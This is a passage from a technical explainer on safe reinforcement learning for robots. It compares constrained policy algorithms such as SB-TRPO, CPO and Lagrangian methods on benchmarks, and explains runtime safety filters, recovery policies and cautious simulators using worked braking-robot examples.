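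The chance of carelessness never reaches exactly zero either, because a policy that gives an action zero probability is infinitely far from the current one in KL divergence. CPO with a zero budget therefore never leaves recovery. However long it trains, the robot enters on at most half of its rollouts and earns at most half the available reward.

### Asking for part of the reduction

Wagner and colleagues' algorithm, safety-biased trust region policy optimisation (SB-TRPO), avoids this by asking for less. At each update it finds the lowest cost it could reach within the trust region, and requires only a fraction β of that reduction:

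cost of new policy ≤ current cost − β × (current cost − lowest reachable cost)

With a current cost of 8, a lowest reachable cost of 4 and β = 0.75, the next policy must have a cost of at most 8 − 0.75 × 4 = 5. The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest reward among those that meet this condition. Setting β to 1 reduces the algorithm to CPO, including its recovery step.

In the doorway example, the difference is visible after one update. Suppose the trust region is just large enough for a full recovery step to reach a policy that enters 44% of the time and is careless in 35% of those cases. That policy has a breach in about 15.4% of rollouts. With β = 0.75, the next policy may have breaches in up to 17.8% of rollouts, and the best policy under that limit enters about 53% of the time and is careless in a third of those cases. The robot then enters more often than it did before the update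 but has fewer breaches. These figures ignore discounting.

Wagner and colleagues prove that if the algorithm solves every update exactly and the problem has finitely many states and actions, the cost converges to the lowest achievable level. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the highest that any policy with this cost can achieve.

Neither condition holds for a neural network that controls continuous joint angles. The practical version computes one step towards higher reward and another towards lower cost, each as large as the trust region permits. It then takes a weighted average of the two, giving the cost step the smallest weight that achieves the required reduction in cost. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1, the cost step would lower it by 4, and the required reduction is 3. The cost step then gets a weight of 0.8, since 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 1 = −3.

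The theorem for this version is much weaker. It shows that a small enough step in the mixed direction lowers the cost, and that it doesn't lower the reward unless the cost step points against the reward gradient. It also assumes exact gradients, but in practice they are estimated from a limited number of rollouts. In one of the paper's tasks, policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes exceeded the limit again for a while.

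SB-TRPO is Wagner and colleagues' own entry in the zero-budget comparison of eleven algorithms mentioned earlier. The seven tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, and each algorithm trained for 20 million steps with five random seeds. The table gives the share of rollouts without a breach, then the average reward when every rollout with a breach counts as zero. "Point" and "Car" are simple driving robots.

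| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | Lagrangian (TRPO version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 81%, 11 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 78%, −0.49 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 93%, −1.3 | 89%, −0.19 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 79%, 0.09 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 75%, 0.23 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 60%, 72 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 99%, −3.8 | 33%, 1.3 |

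In Car Circle, CPO behaves much as the doorway example predicts. It is as safe as SB-TRPO but earns about an eighth of the reward, and videos show its car shuffling back and forth near the centre of the circle. Most of its updates were at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, which suggests that it spent much of training in recovery. On the hopper, however, CPO does as well as SB-TRPO.

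SB-TRPO is the only one of the three with a positive reward on all seven tasks, but on the harder ones this comes with more breaches. In the two Goal tasks, about a third of its rollouts contain a breach, roughly twice as many as with CPO. A robot that breaks a hard limit in a third of its runs is unsafe, so the result is better seen as progress in learning than as a policy ready for use. The comparison may also slightly favor SB-TRPO, because Wagner and colleagues tried several values of β before settling on 0.75, while the other algorithms ran with their library's default settings and a cost limit of zero.

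### Eight methods on the CRAX tasks

Tomilin and colleagues' CRAX benchmark, from June 2026, allows a larger comparison because it simulates up to about a million steps per second on a graphics processor. It covers seven safe-learning methods, but not CPO or SB-TRPO. It also includes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, as a reference. Each method trained for 500 million steps on every task and level, with ten random seeds and a budget of 25.

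The table gives the number of tasks, out of eight, on which each method was safe, meaning that its average final cost was below 25. The numbers in brackets are the counts with a cut-off of 27.

| Method | What it does about cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 (2) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 7 (7) | 3 (3) | 2 (2) |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a multiplier | 7 (8) | 8 (8) | 8 (8) |
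| PPOPID | Adjusts a multiplier by PID control | 8 (8) | 4 (8) | 7 (8) |
| PPOSauté | Shows the policy how much budget is left | 3 (3) | 2 (2) | 1 (1) |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is over budget | 5 (7) | 6 (7) | 6 (7) |
| FOCOPS | Bounds cost within a trust region | 6 (7) | 7 (8) | 7 (8) |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward steps and cost steps | 6 (7) | 5 (7) | 3 (7) |

By the strict count, PPOLag is the safest method, and PPOPID does strangely badly at Level 2, although its four failures there have average costs of only 25.2 to 26.5. These methods steer towards the budget, so their costs often end up very close to it, and small errors can put them on either side. At a cut-off of 27, five of the methods are safe on at least seven tasks at every level. PPOCost and PPOSauté don't improve at all, because their failures are well over the budget.

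Some policies are safe but bad because the robot does almost nothing. At Level 3 of one task, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO all stay far below the budget, but their rewards are 0.1 or less. FOCOPS also earns low rewards on easier walking tasks. When a humanoid has to run within a speed limit at Level 1, FOCOPS earns 228, while PPOLag earns 2,443.

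Unconstrained PPO is safe on two tasks at Level 1 because the limits there are so loose that maximizing reward doesn't lead the robot to break them. A method can therefore appear safe on those tasks without doing anything to enforce the limits.

Among the methods that stayed safe, P3O has the highest reward in 8 of the 24 combinations of task and level, FOCOPS in 6 and PPOLag in only 2. But this ranking depends on settings that have nothing to do with safety. One is the clip, which limits how much each update can change the policy in PPO-based methods. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on a task where the robot pushes a block, the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, well above FOCOPS, and their costs stayed near 25. Those runs used only three seeds, but the effect is far larger than most differences between the methods. The default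 settings were probably holding back plain PPO too, since it gets less than half as much reward as FOCOPS on one Level 2 navigation task, although it is free to ignore the cost.

Tightening the budget reduces reward by more as the budget gets smaller. With PPOLag, reward fell much more when the budget was lowered from 25 to 15 than it rose when the budget was raised from 25 to 35, as the pallet example would suggest.

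Most of these results rely on accurate readings of the robot's joints or of the distance to obstacles. When the policy had to work from camera images, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the robots earned less reward and had more trouble staying within budget.

### Breaches along the way and behind the average

A final cost below the budget of 25 does not show how much cost the robot incurred while learning. Tomilin and colleagues measured this training cost for four methods at Level 1. On the humanoid speed task, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O all finished within budget but exceeded it during training. P3O's excess averaged more than 25 per rollout over the whole of training, which is more than the budget itself. P3O also learned the fastest of the four on average. In the block-pushing and circling tasks, all four methods went noticeably over budget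 because the robot first has to find out which behaviour is unsafe.

Wagner and colleagues do not address breaches during training, because they assume training happens in simulation or another controlled setting. CPO was meant to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit, but its bound is too loose to rely on for a real robot.

A policy with a safe average cost can also have some rollouts with very high costs. *Saute RL* reports the spread of costs as well as the mean for a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. CPO's mean cost was 16.75, but one rollout in ten had a cost of 53 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 73 or more. For an algorithm with no constraint, the corresponding figures were 19.88, 52 and 68. On this task, CPO lowered the mean slightly but did not reduce the cost of the worst rollouts. The Lagrangian method had similar results.

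Sauté, the method proposed in that study, adds the remaining budget to what the policy can observe and penalises the robot once it has used the budget up. Its mean cost was 0.22, at least 99% of its rollouts had no cost, and it lost only a little reward. This improvement did not carry over to CRAX, where Sauté stayed within budget in only 6 of 24 cases. Tomilin and colleagues trace this to the discount applied to the remaining budget. With a discount of 0.95, the robot ignored the limit, and with 0.999 it stayed within the limit but earned little or even negative reward.

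### Walking robots

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from simulated benchmarks. Constrained training has most clearly moved from simulation to real robots in legged locomotion. Engineers who train a robot to walk usually add many small penalties to the reward, such as for high torque, fast joints or jerky movement, and have to choose a weight for each. By using constraints instead, they can avoid choosing most of those weights.

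*Not Only Rewards but Also Constraints* (2024), by Kim, Oh and colleagues, turned most of these penalties into constraints, according to *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026). Its algorithm is a modified form of interior-point policy optimisation, which adds the logarithm of the unused budget to the objective. The logarithm is 2.3 with 10 units left and −2.3 with 0.1 left, and it falls towards minus infinity as the remainder approaches zero, which strongly discourages policies that nearly use up the budget. Stooke and colleagues note that such methods need careful tuning and usually assume that the policy already satisfies the constraint, which an untrained robot's policy may not.

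*Constraints as Terminations* (2024) used a simpler method to teach four-legged robots agile movements. When the robot breaks a limit during training, the rollout ends with some probability, and the robot loses the reward it would still have earned. If the remaining reward is 10 points and the probability is 5%, the robot loses half a point on average. This works like a penalty proportional to the remaining reward, although the designer still has to choose the probabilities.

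A third project from that year, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, compared several algorithms and found that separating constraints from rewards made training simpler and helped policies transfer from the simulator to the real robot.

Researchers have since applied the approach to robots that are harder to control. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) applies it to Bolt, a two-legged robot that balances on point-like feet. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for a legged robot that handles objects, and *ECO* (2026) treats energy use as a constraint in humanoid walking. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) lets engineers set different constraints for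 training and deployment, so they can still adjust the policy within fixed limits once it is running on the robot.

The 2026 work on smoothness limits jerky movement at every step, with separate groups of limits for the upper and lower body. The policies ran on a real Unitree G1 humanoid over several kinds of terrain. The paper still calls constrained training on humanoid hardware an open challenge, and smoothness is a milder requirement than never falling.

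Constraints seem to help these projects mostly by saving the engineer time. They reduce the work of designing a reward, as Mestres and colleagues also found when their humanoid learned to squat.

A successful walk on hardware is also weak evidence about rare breaches. All of these algorithms compare the limit with a cost measured during training, which for most robots happens in a simulator. If the floor is more slippery or the leg heavier than in the simulator, the true cost may be well above the limit, and neither the multiplier nor the trust region will reflect the difference.

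The 2025 work on hierarchical optimisation describes a method by Fan and colleagues that replaces the learned policy's action with a safe one whenever needed to avoid breaking a constraint, including during training.

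## Blocking unsafe actions while the robot moves

A policy trained under constraints may still break a limit when the robot uses it. A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes during operation and, if the action fails, sends the motors a safe one instead. The filter only needs the proposed action, so the policy can be six numbers or a large neural network.

A filter can also run during training, protecting the robot from the bad and unsafe policies the learner tries. This matters most when training happens on real hardware.

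### Why the filter has to look beyond the next step

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s², and it chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. Its stopping distance is

speed² / (2 × braking) = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 m

When the wall is 1.1 m away, the policy proposes to drive on. One more step at this speed covers 0.2 m and leaves 0.9 m. The robot hits nothing during that step, so a filter that checks only the next step allows the action. But the robot needs 1 m to stop, so even with full braking after that step, it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. It had to brake at 1.1 m, which would have stopped it 10 cm from the wall.

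The one-step filter would keep approving actions until the robot was 0.1 m from the wall, because the next step would not end in a collision before then. Full braking from there would barely slow the robot, which would hit the wall at 1.9 m/s. The state at 0.9 m is what Hans and colleagues call supercritical, meaning that the robot has not yet crashed but no action can prevent a crash.

An action is safe only if it leaves the robot able to stay within its limits at every later step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) defines the set of safe actions this way. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) expresses the same idea through a fallback controller, such as one that brakes. Its filter permits an action only if the fallback controller would still have a safe action in every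 state that could follow. If the robot starts in a state where the fallback controller has a safe action, every permitted action leads to another such state, so the filter always has a safe action available.

This guarantee depends on the filter's model of the robot. If the floor is dusty and the wheels can brake at only 1.6 m/s², stopping takes 2² / (2 × 1.6) = 1.25 m. A filter set for 2 m/s² starts braking 1.1 m from the wall, and the robot hits it at about 0.7 m/s. The engineer could set the filter for 1.6 m/s² everywhere, but it would then brake whenever the wall was less than 1.45 m away, and on a good floor the robot would stop up to 45 cm too early.

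### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* condenses the test into one number, h, which is zero or more in the states the filter allows and negative in all others. For the braking robot, h can be the spare stopping distance:

h = distance to the wall − speed² / (2 × braking)

At 2 m/s and 2 m from the wall, h is 2 − 1 = 1. The filter then permits an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − k) × h(current state)

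where k is a number above 0 and at most 1. (In continuous time the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −k × h, and k is a rate per second.) If h starts at zero or more, the inequality keeps it there. *CBF-RL* (2025) uses the standard term *forward-invariant* for a set of states that the robot never leaves once it is inside.

A smaller k makes the filter step in earlier. In the example, one more step at full speed lowers h from 1 to 0.8. With k = 0.2, the filter barely permits this. With k = 0.1, h has to stay at 0.9 or above, so the robot must already brake at about 1 m/s², half its maximum braking. With k = 1, the filter doesn't step in until the last possible step, and then it brakes hard.

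Full braking always satisfies the inequality, because it reduces the stopping distance exactly as fast as the robot approaches the wall. Every allowed state therefore has at least one action that satisfies the inequality, which makes h a valid barrier function. The distance to the wall alone would not work as h, because a fast robot just in front of the wall has a positive distance but no action that will keep it positive.

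A robot with many joints usually has many actions that satisfy the inequality, and the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. If dh/dt depends linearly on the action, as it does for many mechanical systems, finding the closest action is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly enough for every control step.

Finding h is harder. Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, call it exceptionally difficult for legged robots, whose feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground. Engineers often resort to a simplified model of the robot, but the safety guarantee can fail if the model leaves out a contact. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability removes the need to guess h by computing the states from which the robot can still stay safe. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values per variable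 has 10,000 points for the braking robot, which has two variables, and 10⁴⁸ points for a robot with twelve joint angles and twelve joint speeds.

Barrier functions can also handle randomness, though the guarantee becomes a probability. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a function B that is low where the robot starts and high in unsafe states, the reverse of h. Suppose B is at most η at the start and at least ν in every unsafe state, and that it rises by at most c per step on average. A theorem from 1967 then gives

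P(reaching an unsafe state within T steps) ≤ (η + cT) / ν

With η = 1, ν = 100 and c = 0.01, the bound is 6% for 500 steps but 51% for 5,000. Unless c is zero, the bound becomes useless over a long enough run. Majumdar and colleagues learn B from data while the policy trains, and replace actions that B marks as unsafe. They tested the method on simulated control problems.

### The nearest safe action, and what to do when there is none

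Choosing the safe action closest to the proposed one is called *projection*:

minimise (action − proposed action)², subject to the action being safe

In the example with k = 0.1, if the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², projection replaces that action with braking at about 1 m/s².

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes several weaknesses of this method. The nearest safe action may be a poor one for the task. If the safety test is a neural network, searching for the nearest safe action at every step is slow on a robot with many joints. Projection also cannot return an action when no safe one exists. At 0.9 m from the wall, every action ends in a collision, but full braking lowers the impact speed from 2 m/s to 0.6 m/s, so the choice of action still matters.

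Their own filter learns to predict the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards:

Q(state, action) = the larger of (harm now) and (lowest Q available in the next state)

Suppose harm is how far the robot is past the front of the wall, so harm is negative before the robot reaches the wall. At 1.1 m from the wall, the current harm is −1.1 whatever the robot does. But Q is −0.1 for braking and +0.1 for driving on, so the filter can distinguish the two actions before a collision.

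A second network learns to correct the policy's proposals by minimising

(change to the action)² + λ × (predicted harm, if above zero)

The full version also includes a safety margin. When a safe action exists and λ is large, the filter chooses an action close to the nearest safe one. When no safe action exists, it chooses one close to the action with the least predicted harm. The filter therefore needs no separate emergency mode.

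In simulation, a humanoid with 29 joints walked while keeping clear of a protected region. It stayed safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. In another task, a strong push left the robot unable to both keep its balance and protect the person next to it, and it learned to fall away from the person. These are good results for such a complicated body, but 99.95% still means one failure in 2,000. Zhang and colleagues describe the learned test as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

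### Moving along the limit

ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) lets the learner choose only from safe actions, so there are no unsafe ones to correct. Its developers explain the idea in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) with a point on a sphere, which never leaves the surface if its velocity is always tangent to the sphere.

Most limits on a robot are inequalities, which do not define a surface. ATACOM turns each into an equation by adding a *slack variable* μ, which measures how far the robot is from the limit. For example, "joint angle at most 90°" becomes "joint angle + μ = 90°". The combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface, and the learner chooses movements along it.

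The method also makes the slack, μ, harder to use up as it shrinks. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the factor e^(βμ) − 1 controls this and falls to zero at the limit. For one joint and one limit, with β = 10 and tangent directions scaled to unit length, the robot keeps about 99% of the requested movement when μ is 0.2, 86% at 0.1, 10% at 0.01, and none at the limit.

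A real controller acts in discrete steps, and a straight step along a curved surface always ends slightly off it. ATACOM therefore adds a correction that pulls the robot back. Its developers acknowledge that discrete steps make some violation unavoidable, although faster control makes violations smaller. They consider this a minor problem because real sensors and motors are imprecise anyway. That is reasonable if the limit leaves a margin before damage occurs.

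ATACOM quickly learned good policies with few violations in simulated air hockey, first with a flat, simplified arm and then with a Kuka industrial arm. The Kuka had to keep its mallet on the playing surface without hitting the table with the rest of the arm. A later study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), moved the task to a real robot, which learned a safe policy. The study also proves a bound on how far disturbances can push the robot past its limits.

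ATACOM has a second weakness, similar to the one in the braking example. Its developers say it ensures safety at each step, but not in the long term when something outside the robot's control is working against it. They compare this to prey that dodges every predator and still ends up surrounded.

Magliano and colleagues fixed another problem with the original method, which slows movement away from a limit as much as movement towards it. A joint with 0.01 of slack left retreats at only 10% of the intended speed, so the robot tends to linger near the boundary. Their version ignores any limit that the action would move away from. In three simulated tasks, robots learned faster with this change and mostly performed better, with fewer or similar violations after the first stage of training. The Kuka arm hit the puck harder and scored more goals, but its faster movements sometimes caused small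 violations because the filter's model leaves out the motor torques and the low-level controller.

In a comparison with the new version, a learner with no safety layer could not learn the Kuka task at all. On two other tasks, its final policy still broke the limits, and part of its score came from doing so.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

The filters described so far correct one action at a time. A robot that is about to fall may need a sequence of coordinated movements, which a separate *recovery policy* can provide.

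The legged robot in Google Research's 2022 experiments had a safeguard of this kind. A recovery policy took over when the robot was close to falling but could still save itself, for instance when its body was too low or tilted too far. The engineers adjusted which states triggered the policy on the real robot while it moved at random. The recovery policy handed control back once an approximate model of the robot predicted that the states ahead were safe.

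With this arrangement, the robot learned an energy-saving gait and a narrow "catwalk" gait without falling. Balancing on two legs, the task in which recovery use stayed high, was harder, and the robot fell four times even though it had already practised in simulation.

The reward penalized triggering the recovery policy, which probably explains part of the drop in its use during training. The four falls show that the recovery policy did not always work. The supporting theory does not account for uncertainty in the model, and the engineers tuned some of the switching rules by hand.

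### Simulating the way out before each action

*Model predictive shielding* simulates each action before the robot takes it, followed by a backup manoeuvre, and permits the action only if the manoeuvre keeps the robot safe. It needs no barrier function. For the braking robot at 1.1 m, the computer simulates one more step of driving and then full braking, finds that the robot would hit the wall, and brakes immediately. The simulation can use a detailed model, and its computing time does not grow exponentially with the number of joints, as the size of a grid does.

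The usual backup manoeuvre doesn't take the task into account, so a shielded robot can stay safe but fail to finish its task. Jin and colleagues show this in small grid worlds, where an agent learned the shortest route to a goal and then encountered new obstacles on it. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. With a shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", it stayed in front of the obstacle permanently, so its policy was bad rather than unsafe in the terms used earlier.

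With the predictive shield, the agent looks for a better alternative if the learned route becomes unsafe within the next few steps. It relearns the value of nearby moves in its model of the world, with the shield active there too, then takes the best first move and repeats the process. The agent went round in a loop when it predicted nothing beyond the current step, but with one step of prediction it found a way round the obstacle, and its routes were on average 6% longer than the best possible.

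A longer prediction improved the routes only slightly, to 5% above the best, and raised the computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step. Both times are far too long for a robot that has to choose an action every 0.1 seconds.

The simple shield performed best in another world, where a gate on the route opened at the third step and waiting happened to be the best choice. Walking around would have been better if the gate had stayed shut until the seventh step or later. Moving obstacles are even harder to handle, because the shield has to avoid every cell an obstacle might reach to guarantee safety. An obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the cells in these grids.

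### How a filter changes what the policy learns

A filter that runs during training separates the action that the policy proposed from the action that the robot performed. The designer has to decide how the learner should treat the difference. Markgraf and colleagues compare two options:

- **The filter belongs to the environment.** The learner records its own proposal and treats the correction as part of how the world responds.
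- **The filter belongs to the policy.** The learner records the corrected action and calculates how a change in its proposal would have changed that action.

They prove that the highest achievable return is the same either way. For one common group of algorithms, which choose actions with some randomness and estimate only the value of states, every update is also identical. The two options differ for *deterministic* policies, which always choose the same action in the same state.

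Both have a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*. Suppose the nearest safe action is to brake at 1 m/s². The filter returns that action whether the policy proposes to speed up at 1 m/s², hold its speed, or brake at 0.5 m/s². All three proposals earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell from the reward that braking at 0.5 m/s² was nearly right.

When the filter is part of the environment, the estimated value of all these proposals should be the same, so there is no slope to follow. In practice the estimate always has some error, which can keep the learner changing its proposals. When the filter is part of the policy, the slope in this direction is exactly zero, because a small change in the proposal does not change the action. This agrees with the experiments, which used a deterministic algorithm. The two options did about equally well at balancing a pendulum,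 but on the three harder tasks the environment version did clearly better, and some runs of the policy version never settled on a solution.

The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. With a weight of 1, the proposal to speed up at 1 m/s² then incurs a penalty of (1 + 1)² = 4, while the proposal to brake at 0.5 m/s² incurs a penalty of 0.25. This difference now gives the learner a direction in which to change its proposals. Markgraf and colleagues cite work by Bejarano and colleagues that found a benefit from such penalties on a real quadrotor drone.

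One remedy for the policy version is to add a separate network that predicts future penalties. With this remedy or a simpler one, the policy version matched or beat the environment version on all four tasks. But it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, so it makes sense to start with the environment version with a penalty.

If a filter always corrects a policy's mistakes during training, the policy may never learn to avoid them, and may make them if somebody later switches the filter off. *CBF-RL* uses the filter in training so that the policy learns the limits, and its humanoid then climbs stairs without the filter. This saves computation on the robot, but nothing checks the policy's actions in situations that training did not cover. Zhang and colleagues keep the filter and train the policy to maximize its reward with the filter in place. In theory, a perfect filter and perfect training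 would produce the best safe policy.

### Learning from rollouts that a recovery policy interrupts

A recovery policy complicates learning further because it may control the robot for many steps in a row. Algorithms such as PPO assume that the current policy chose every action in the rollout. If they treat the recovery policy's actions as the learner's own, they attribute the results to the wrong policy, which biases the update.

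The standard correction weights each action by its probability under the learner's policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. Many recovery controllers always choose the same action in a given state, and then there is no probability density to divide by. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, avoid the division by leaving the recovery steps out of the sum:

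gradient = average of [R × (sum of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the steps where the learner was in control)]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability density that the learner's policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to that policy's parameters. The return R still covers the whole rollout, including what happens after the recovery policy takes over. Leaving out the gradient terms for the recovery steps causes no bias, because changing the learner's policy does not change how the recovery policy acts in a given state. The result is the exact gradient of the expected return for the two policies acting together. That return is the right objective only if the recovery policy stays on the robot after training.

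SafeExplorer adds two more components. One calculates the value of states where recovery takes over, and the other teaches the learner to imitate successful recoveries. The table shows the average number of falls over all of training in three simulated walking tasks. Recovery RL, an older method adapted here to work with PPO, hands over control but does not correct the bias.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Unitree Go1 |
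|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no protection | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

SafeExplorer is the only method with low counts on all three robots. The two constrained methods match or beat its counts on HalfCheetah. CPO has about the same count as SafeExplorer on Ant but earns less than half the reward there. On the Go1, CPO falls more than twice as often as PPO with no protection.

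These counts exclude falls that happened while the recovery policies were learning. Including those falls reduces the advantage over PPO from 255 times fewer falls to 21 times fewer on HalfCheetah, from 43 to 2 on Ant, and from 21 to 2.8 on the Go1. An engineer who already has a recovery controller, or can reuse one for many tasks, keeps more of the advantage.

The results also do not show that the bias was the main problem. A version that corrected only the bias had the lowest reward of any variant on HalfCheetah. A version that left the bias in earned competitive or higher rewards on HalfCheetah and the Go1, but fell 11 times as often as the complete method on HalfCheetah and 3.4 times as often on the Go1. On Ant, where the recovery policy often fails, imitating only the successful recoveries made the biggest difference. Without it, at most two of ten training runs reached the target reward,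 while all ten did with the complete method.

A recovery controller can also be too weak to use. With weak recovery controllers, a two-legged walker fell about three times as often as with plain PPO and learned nothing useful. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery controller succeeds on its own before using it in training.

### Recent tests on hardware

Researchers have put several of these filters on real walking robots. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes tests of a barrier-function filter on TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints, which had to balance on one leg, keep both hands inside a permitted area during tai chi movements, and avoid obstacles while a person steered it remotely. Zhang and colleagues ran their humanoid policies on a real Unitree G1, but they describe these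 runs as qualitative demonstrations, so the 99.95% figure applies only to the simulator.

Shirwatkar and colleagues probably have the strongest recent hardware result. They report substantially fewer safety violations on a four-legged robot in cluttered surroundings, with little change to its intended path. The robot, a Unitree Go2, has to avoid stepping on things like phones, packages and cables. Its walking policy takes a target position for each foot and works out the joint movements. The filter adjusts only these targets, which change much more slowly than motor commands, so the computer has time to run a detailed simulation.

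The planner simulates the next five footsteps about three times a second, using a full physics model of the robot. If it predicts a collision, it tries 512 variations of the footsteps, shifts the plan towards the ones that score best, and repeats this twice more. Meanwhile, the walking policy continues to produce 50 actions per second.

In simulation, this method led to fewer collisions than a barrier function or a reachability filter, both of which used a much simpler model of the robot. The robot still touched an obstacle in about 30 time steps per episode, partly because its feet do not always land where the plan puts them. The method also penalizes collisions heavily in its search instead of ruling them out with a hard constraint.

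The filter needs the shape and position of every obstacle in advance, which a rescue robot in a collapsed building would not have. Its predictions also come from a simulator. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the filter can allow a step that ends in a fall, just as the braking robot hit the wall on the dusty floor.

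## Cautious simulators: rejecting a policy before it reaches the robot

A simulator with the wrong friction or mass can pass a policy that breaks the real robot, or reject one that would have worked. The first error is worse because it may destroy hardware or injure somebody, while the second only sacrifices some reward. Pecka and colleagues define a *cautious simulator* as a model that can never classify a policy as safe if that policy is unsafe in the real world, although it may classify safe policies as unsafe.

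| | Safe on the real robot | Unsafe on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator passes the policy | Correct | False-safe error, never allowed |
| Simulator rejects the policy | False-unsafe error, allowed | Correct |

An engineer uses a cautious simulator to check a whole policy before running it on the robot, whereas a safety filter checks actions while the robot moves. The engineer simulates a complete rollout and runs the policy on the robot only if the simulated rollout breaks no limit. The simulation can be slow and detailed because it finishes before the robot moves. But if the simulator is wrong, there is no second check to stop an unsafe action during the real rollout.

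By this definition, a simulator that rejects every policy is perfectly cautious, so a useful one must also accept a good share of the safe policies.

### How to make a simulator err on the safe side

Pecka and colleagues suggest designing the simulator to be pessimistic from the start, or adding noise to its inputs and outputs and trying several values of each uncertain parameter, such as the way the tracks grip the soil. For parameters that strongly affect the outcome, they take the worst result as the verdict:

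verdict = lowest value of S(policy, θ) over all tested parameter values θ

S is 1 for a safe rollout and 0 for an unsafe one, so one unsafe rollout is enough to reject the policy.

Suppose the robot from the previous section is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s, and the engineer believes it can brake at between 1.6 and 2 m/s². She simulates braking at 1.6, 1.8 and 2 m/s², which gives stopping distances of 1.25 m, 1.11 m and 1 m. A policy that starts braking 1.2 m from the wall crashes in the first simulation, so she rejects it. If the real floor allows 2 m/s², the policy was safe and rejecting it was a false-unsafe error.

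A policy that brakes at 1.3 m passes all three tests. But if the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1.2 m/s², it needs 1.67 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. This is a false-safe error, even though the engineer used the worst of the tested outcomes. The method is cautious only if the real value lies inside the tested range.

The tests also have to include the worst value. For braking, that is always at the low end of the range, but for track friction at the pallet it may be in the middle. With very low friction the robot might never get onto the pallet, and with high friction it might climb steadily, but with friction in between it might climb halfway and then slide back hard. An engineer who tested only the two extremes would miss this.

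The number of rollouts grows quickly as more values are tested. Three values for each of six parameters make 729 combinations, and checking 2,000 policies against all of them would take almost 1.5 million rollouts.

When a simulator includes random noise, each policy also needs to be tested repeatedly. A policy that fails in 30% of noisy simulations has a 70% chance of passing one, but only about a 3% chance of passing ten in a row.

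None of this helps with physics that the simulator leaves out. If a simulated pallet can't break, no choice of friction will show that a real plank might snap under the robot. Pecka and colleagues therefore limit their claim to simulators that reproduce all the important interactions.

### Averaging over the uncertainty

Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, found a way to test many parameter values with less computation. In their simulated task, one robot arm picks up a box and hands it to another, but the mass of the box and the friction of the grippers are uncertain. They test a 48 × 48 grid of mass and friction values, 2,304 combinations in all.

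Simulating the whole handover 2,304 times would take too long, so the method simulates it once with typical values and finds the moments when the box is closest to slipping or a motor is closest to its torque limit. It then recomputes a single time step at each of those moments for every combination of mass and friction. These calculations are independent, so a computer can run them in parallel.

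The weakness is that each recomputed step starts from the state that the typical box had reached. A much heavier box might have slipped earlier or be hanging at a different angle by then.

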